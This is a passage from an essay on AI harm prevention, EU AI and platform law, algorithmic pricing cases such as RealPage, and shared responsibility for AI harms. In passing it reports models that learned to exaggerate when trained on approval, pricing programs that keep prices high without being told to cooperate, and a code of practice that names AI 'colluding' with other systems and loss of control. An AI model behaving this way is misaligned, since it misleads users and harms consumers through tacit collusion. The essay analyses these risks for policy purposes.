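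## What prevention and the law need to know about dispositions

The best explanation of a harm does not always show the best way to prevent it. Growing use may explain why chatbots give more false answers than they used to, but a regulator who wants fewer false answers may find it easier to change the chatbots than to limit their use. Courts usually also have to decide whether anyone is at fault.

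### Causes within reach

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argued that one thing causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention changes the supposed cause without affecting the outcome by any other route. Pushing down a barometer's needle doesn't bring on a storm, so a low reading doesn't cause storms, although it predicts them well. Woodward doesn't require that anyone be able to carry out the intervention, so the Moon counts as a cause of tides even though nobody can move it. But people who want to prevent a harm need a cause they can change, and it may not be the one that best explains the harm.

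Suppose people ask chatbots 100 million questions a day, and 10 per cent of the answers contain a serious error. A year later they ask 500 million, and better models have reduced the error rate to 8 per cent. Serious errors have risen from 10 million a day to 40 million. The models' tendency to make mistakes can't explain the rise, because it has weakened. But to get back to 10 million errors by limiting use, a government would have to stop three-quarters of the questions. Developers could do the same by cutting the error rate to 2 per cent.

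A single developer could make a large difference. If one model answers 300 million questions a day, 60 per cent of the total, and its developer reduces its error rate from 8 to 2 per cent, total daily errors fall from 40 million to 22 million. If human advisers answered those questions at 100 a day each, the same improvement would require changing the habits of 3 million people. But a faulty update spreads just as easily. If the model's error rate rose from 8 to 10 per cent instead, there would be 6 million more errors a day.

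Competition limits what retraining can achieve. The retrained model might make fewer errors because it more often admits that it doesn't know, but a third of its users might then leave for rivals that always have an answer. Errors would fall only to 28 million, and if all its users left, they would return to 40 million. Training on customers' approval could also bring back the model's old habits, just as it led El and Zou's models to exaggerate. As the Lucas critique implies, officials have to consider how people will respond to the change.

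How much officials must know about dispositions depends on the measure they choose. They can ban a practice without knowing why anyone engages in it. To set a fine, they have to assume that firms respond to money. If a practice earns a firm 10 million dollars and officials have a 10 per cent chance of detecting it, only a fine above 100 million will deter a firm that cares only about expected profit. A founder who would risk the fine out of conviction may stop only if a court sends inspectors. Before ordering a developer to retrain a model, officials need to know how that model behaves.

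Prevention and the law also depend on who is able to act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. A company that runs all the agents in a system can change any of them. When several companies share a platform under agreed rules, each controls only its own agents. On the open internet, nobody governs the whole system, and some failures are outside any existing organisation's control. Fully explaining such a failure would not enable anyone to prevent it.

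### Two European laws

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* applies a three-part definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which the Act equates with the abilities of the most advanced ones. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations.

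This definition is based on what a model can do, not on what it tends to do or on anyone's motives. It is not structural either, because it places the source of the risk in one class of models. If ten employers reject the same qualified applicants because they all use one cheap, older model, the harm is system-wide, but the model may fall outside the definition.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that, under current law, a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. False answers may fail this test, since newer models tend to give fewer of them. In the chatbot example, errors quadrupled while the models improved. Hacker and colleagues see one narrow way around this, which is to argue that advanced models do more harm with fewer errors because their false claims are more convincing. They would prefer legislators to drop the restriction to the most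 advanced models.

Dispositions matter much more in the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act. There, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists possible sources of systemic risk. Developers should consider a model's capabilities and its propensities, such as discriminatory bias, disregard for legal duties and "colluding" with other AI systems. They should also consider its circumstances, including how many people use it and which other AI systems it interacts with.

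The duties are narrower than the lists. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Concentration of power is only one of the examples they should draw on when looking for other risks. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

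Developers also know little about the markets in which customers use their models. The code calls for tests that match a model's expected use, so a developer that expects shops to set prices with its model has good reason to let copies of the model compete in a simulated market. But it may not know that most of the shops in one town have bought its model.

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks from the design or use of their services. These include risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The assessment starts from effects on society, so if a feed rewards outrage, the platform should consider the effect on elections even if its engineers only wanted people to stay longer.

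Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. That seems right for harms such as the loss of trust in news, where the outcome is easier to recognise than the responsible model. But each platform assesses only its own service, so there may be no one responsible for assessing a harm that several platforms cause together. The law also doesn't cover AI models that no large platform uses. Platforms have an interest in describing risks as misuse by their users, and Liberties and EPD, two European civil-society organisations, check for this when they review the platforms' reports.

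### Prices without an agreement

Competition law depends more on what people had in mind. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but a firm may generally raise its prices because it expects its rivals to follow. Two neighbouring petrol stations can match each other's prices without breaking this law, even if drivers pay as much as they would if the owners had secretly agreed on them. The lawyer Donald Turner gave an influential reason for the distinction in 1962. A court can order firms to stop making agreements, but it is hard to see what it could order the petrol stations to do, since any sensible owner considers the other station's price when setting their own.

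Software can make such parallel prices more common. In the pricing experiments, programs kept prices high without being told to cooperate, so a court would have found no agreement to prohibit. Cases where competitors use the same supplier are harder to classify, because each firm has a contract with the supplier but perhaps none with its rivals.

The best-known case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield* (2026), a statement by Oregon's attorney general reprinted in Oregon Business Report, says landlords had to give RealPage private information about their rents, discounts and upcoming vacancies. RealPage allegedly pooled this information to recommend rents and pressed property managers to accept the recommendations automatically. The US Justice Department sees no need to prove a backroom deal or direct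 communication between landlords, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*.

Courts disagree about how much plaintiffs must show. In 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. The appeals court that covers New Jersey has since revived claims against casino-hotels in Atlantic City.

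Much of the RealPage litigation has ended in settlements, but some continues. The Justice Department settled with the company in November 2025. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). The court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). Nine states are pursuing their own suit, which a judge refused to dismiss in October. That month another judge approved settlements of $359.9 million between renters and 41 landlords, who deny breaking the law. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that RealPage is not part of those settlements and that the renters' case against it continues. In Washington, D.C., a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the city's suit, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.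 None of these outcomes establishes whether the landlords had an agreement.

The remedies in the RealPage case hardly depend on anyone's dispositions. RealPage must stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and must not train its models on data from current leases. The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), which binds one of the landlords, defines sensitive information partly by whether someone could reasonably use it to work out a property's rents, supply or demand. An inspector can check where such data went without asking why a landlord shared it.

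But landlords' software can presumably still use the rents that rivals advertise. A later judgment in the federal case, published by the US Department of Justice, treats asking prices and discounts as public if landlords give them to anyone looking for a flat. The programs in the pricing experiments reached high prices without private information from their rivals, so remedies of this kind would not have prevented those prices.

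California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025, and neither entirely drops the mental element. California's Assembly Bill 325 prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. A plaintiff still has to prove the agreement, although her complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The law also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm from coercing others into adopting its prices. That rule doesn't require an agreement or mention knowledge or intent, but coercion is usually deliberate.

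New York's law covers only residential rents. It treats landlords as having agreed not to compete if they knowingly or recklessly follow the recommendations of software that coordinates rents. The state must therefore prove that a landlord acted knowingly or recklessly, but not that she had an understanding with any other landlord. Neither law clearly covers two sellers whose separate programs learn to keep prices high.

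In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that the law should prohibit pricing programs with certain properties, whatever their owners intended. This would weaken Turner's objection, because a court can order a company to change a program, even though it can't order a manager to forget what her rival charges. An order to remove a program's memory of past prices might work, since Calvano and colleagues' programs needed that memory to keep profits high. However, a program that ignores rivals' past prices might also be slow to match their discounts. Regulators would have to test programs against one another to find out which properties do more harm than good. They would need to understand the software's dispositions in detail, but wouldn't need to know its owner's.

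### Many hands

Prevention need not involve blame, but people who suffer a harm often want to know who was responsible. When many officials contribute to a decision, it may be impossible to find anyone responsible for all of it. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". Srinivasan (2026) describes a similar problem in products where one AI agent divides a task among specialised agents, often from different companies. Srinivasan argues that the liability rules now under development assume a single agent, and that governments should require systems for tracing what each agent did.

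Such records would help when one agent gives another a wrong figure. They would help less with the ten news developers, because we already know what each of them did, and at a gain of 6 no single refusal would have prevented the harm.

Another approach is to blame the group. *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, an essay from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, discusses Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the health service gave patients contaminated blood products. The British state was fully culpable, even though each individual's fault may have been very small. The essay applies the same reasoning to groups that include AI systems. It argues that we can't always blame just the humans in such a group, because they may not form a group that can act on its own, just as a company's left-handed employees don't.

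This approach works well for a company, whose managers and procedures let it decide to act differently. Ten competing developers share no such procedures, so there may be no group to blame for what happens in their market.

### Responsibility without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought people could share responsibility for such an outcome without being to blame for it. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) she imagined Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer is converting her building. Sandy spends her savings on a car to get to work. She then finds a flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, so she may become homeless. Everyone she dealt with may have followed the rules and treated her decently.

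Young distinguished responsibility for a structure from liability, where someone does wrong and deserves blame. On her account, responsibility for a structure is forward-looking. People who take part in the processes that put Sandy at risk share a duty to change them, which they can usually do only by acting together. How much each should do depends on their power over the structure, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to organise. Buddeberg, in an article that takes up Young's work, argues that our shared responsibility for AI includes examining the norms by which we judge it.

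Critics worry that structural accounts excuse powerful decision-makers. If competition explains why developers cut their testing, a chief executive can present herself as one participant among many. But focusing on individuals can also excuse the powerful. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) discusses fans who criticised Taylor Swift for allegedly using AI in a music video, and argues that moralising about individual use draws attention away from companies and governments.

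Young answered the critics that those with the most power over a structure have the most responsibility for changing it. A tenant, a small landlord and the head of a software company all take part in the rental market, but only the last can change what the software recommends to every landlord who uses it. Young also still held people who do wrong to blame in the ordinary sense. Structural explanations leave room for such blame because some structures are created by one company. If a company designs a system that pools competitors' private data, it can't excuse itself by pointing to the incentives the system creates.

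The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a harder objection in her foreword to Young's book. If people are never to blame for neglecting a forward-looking responsibility, they can put it off for ever. Nussbaum thought that people who could have acted but did not are at fault once the time to act has passed.

This seems right where one company could prevent much of a harm at a reasonable cost. In the chatbot example, the developer that answers 60 per cent of the questions may not be to blame for the rise in errors, which came from growing use. But if it knows that retraining would prevent 18 million errors a day and does nothing, we can blame it for that, and its inaction is good evidence of its disposition. A developer that answers 2 per cent of the questions could prevent only 600,000 errors a day. It should still prevent them, but it would have to work with others to reduce the total by much,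 for instance by supporting an enforceable rule instead of another voluntary pledge.
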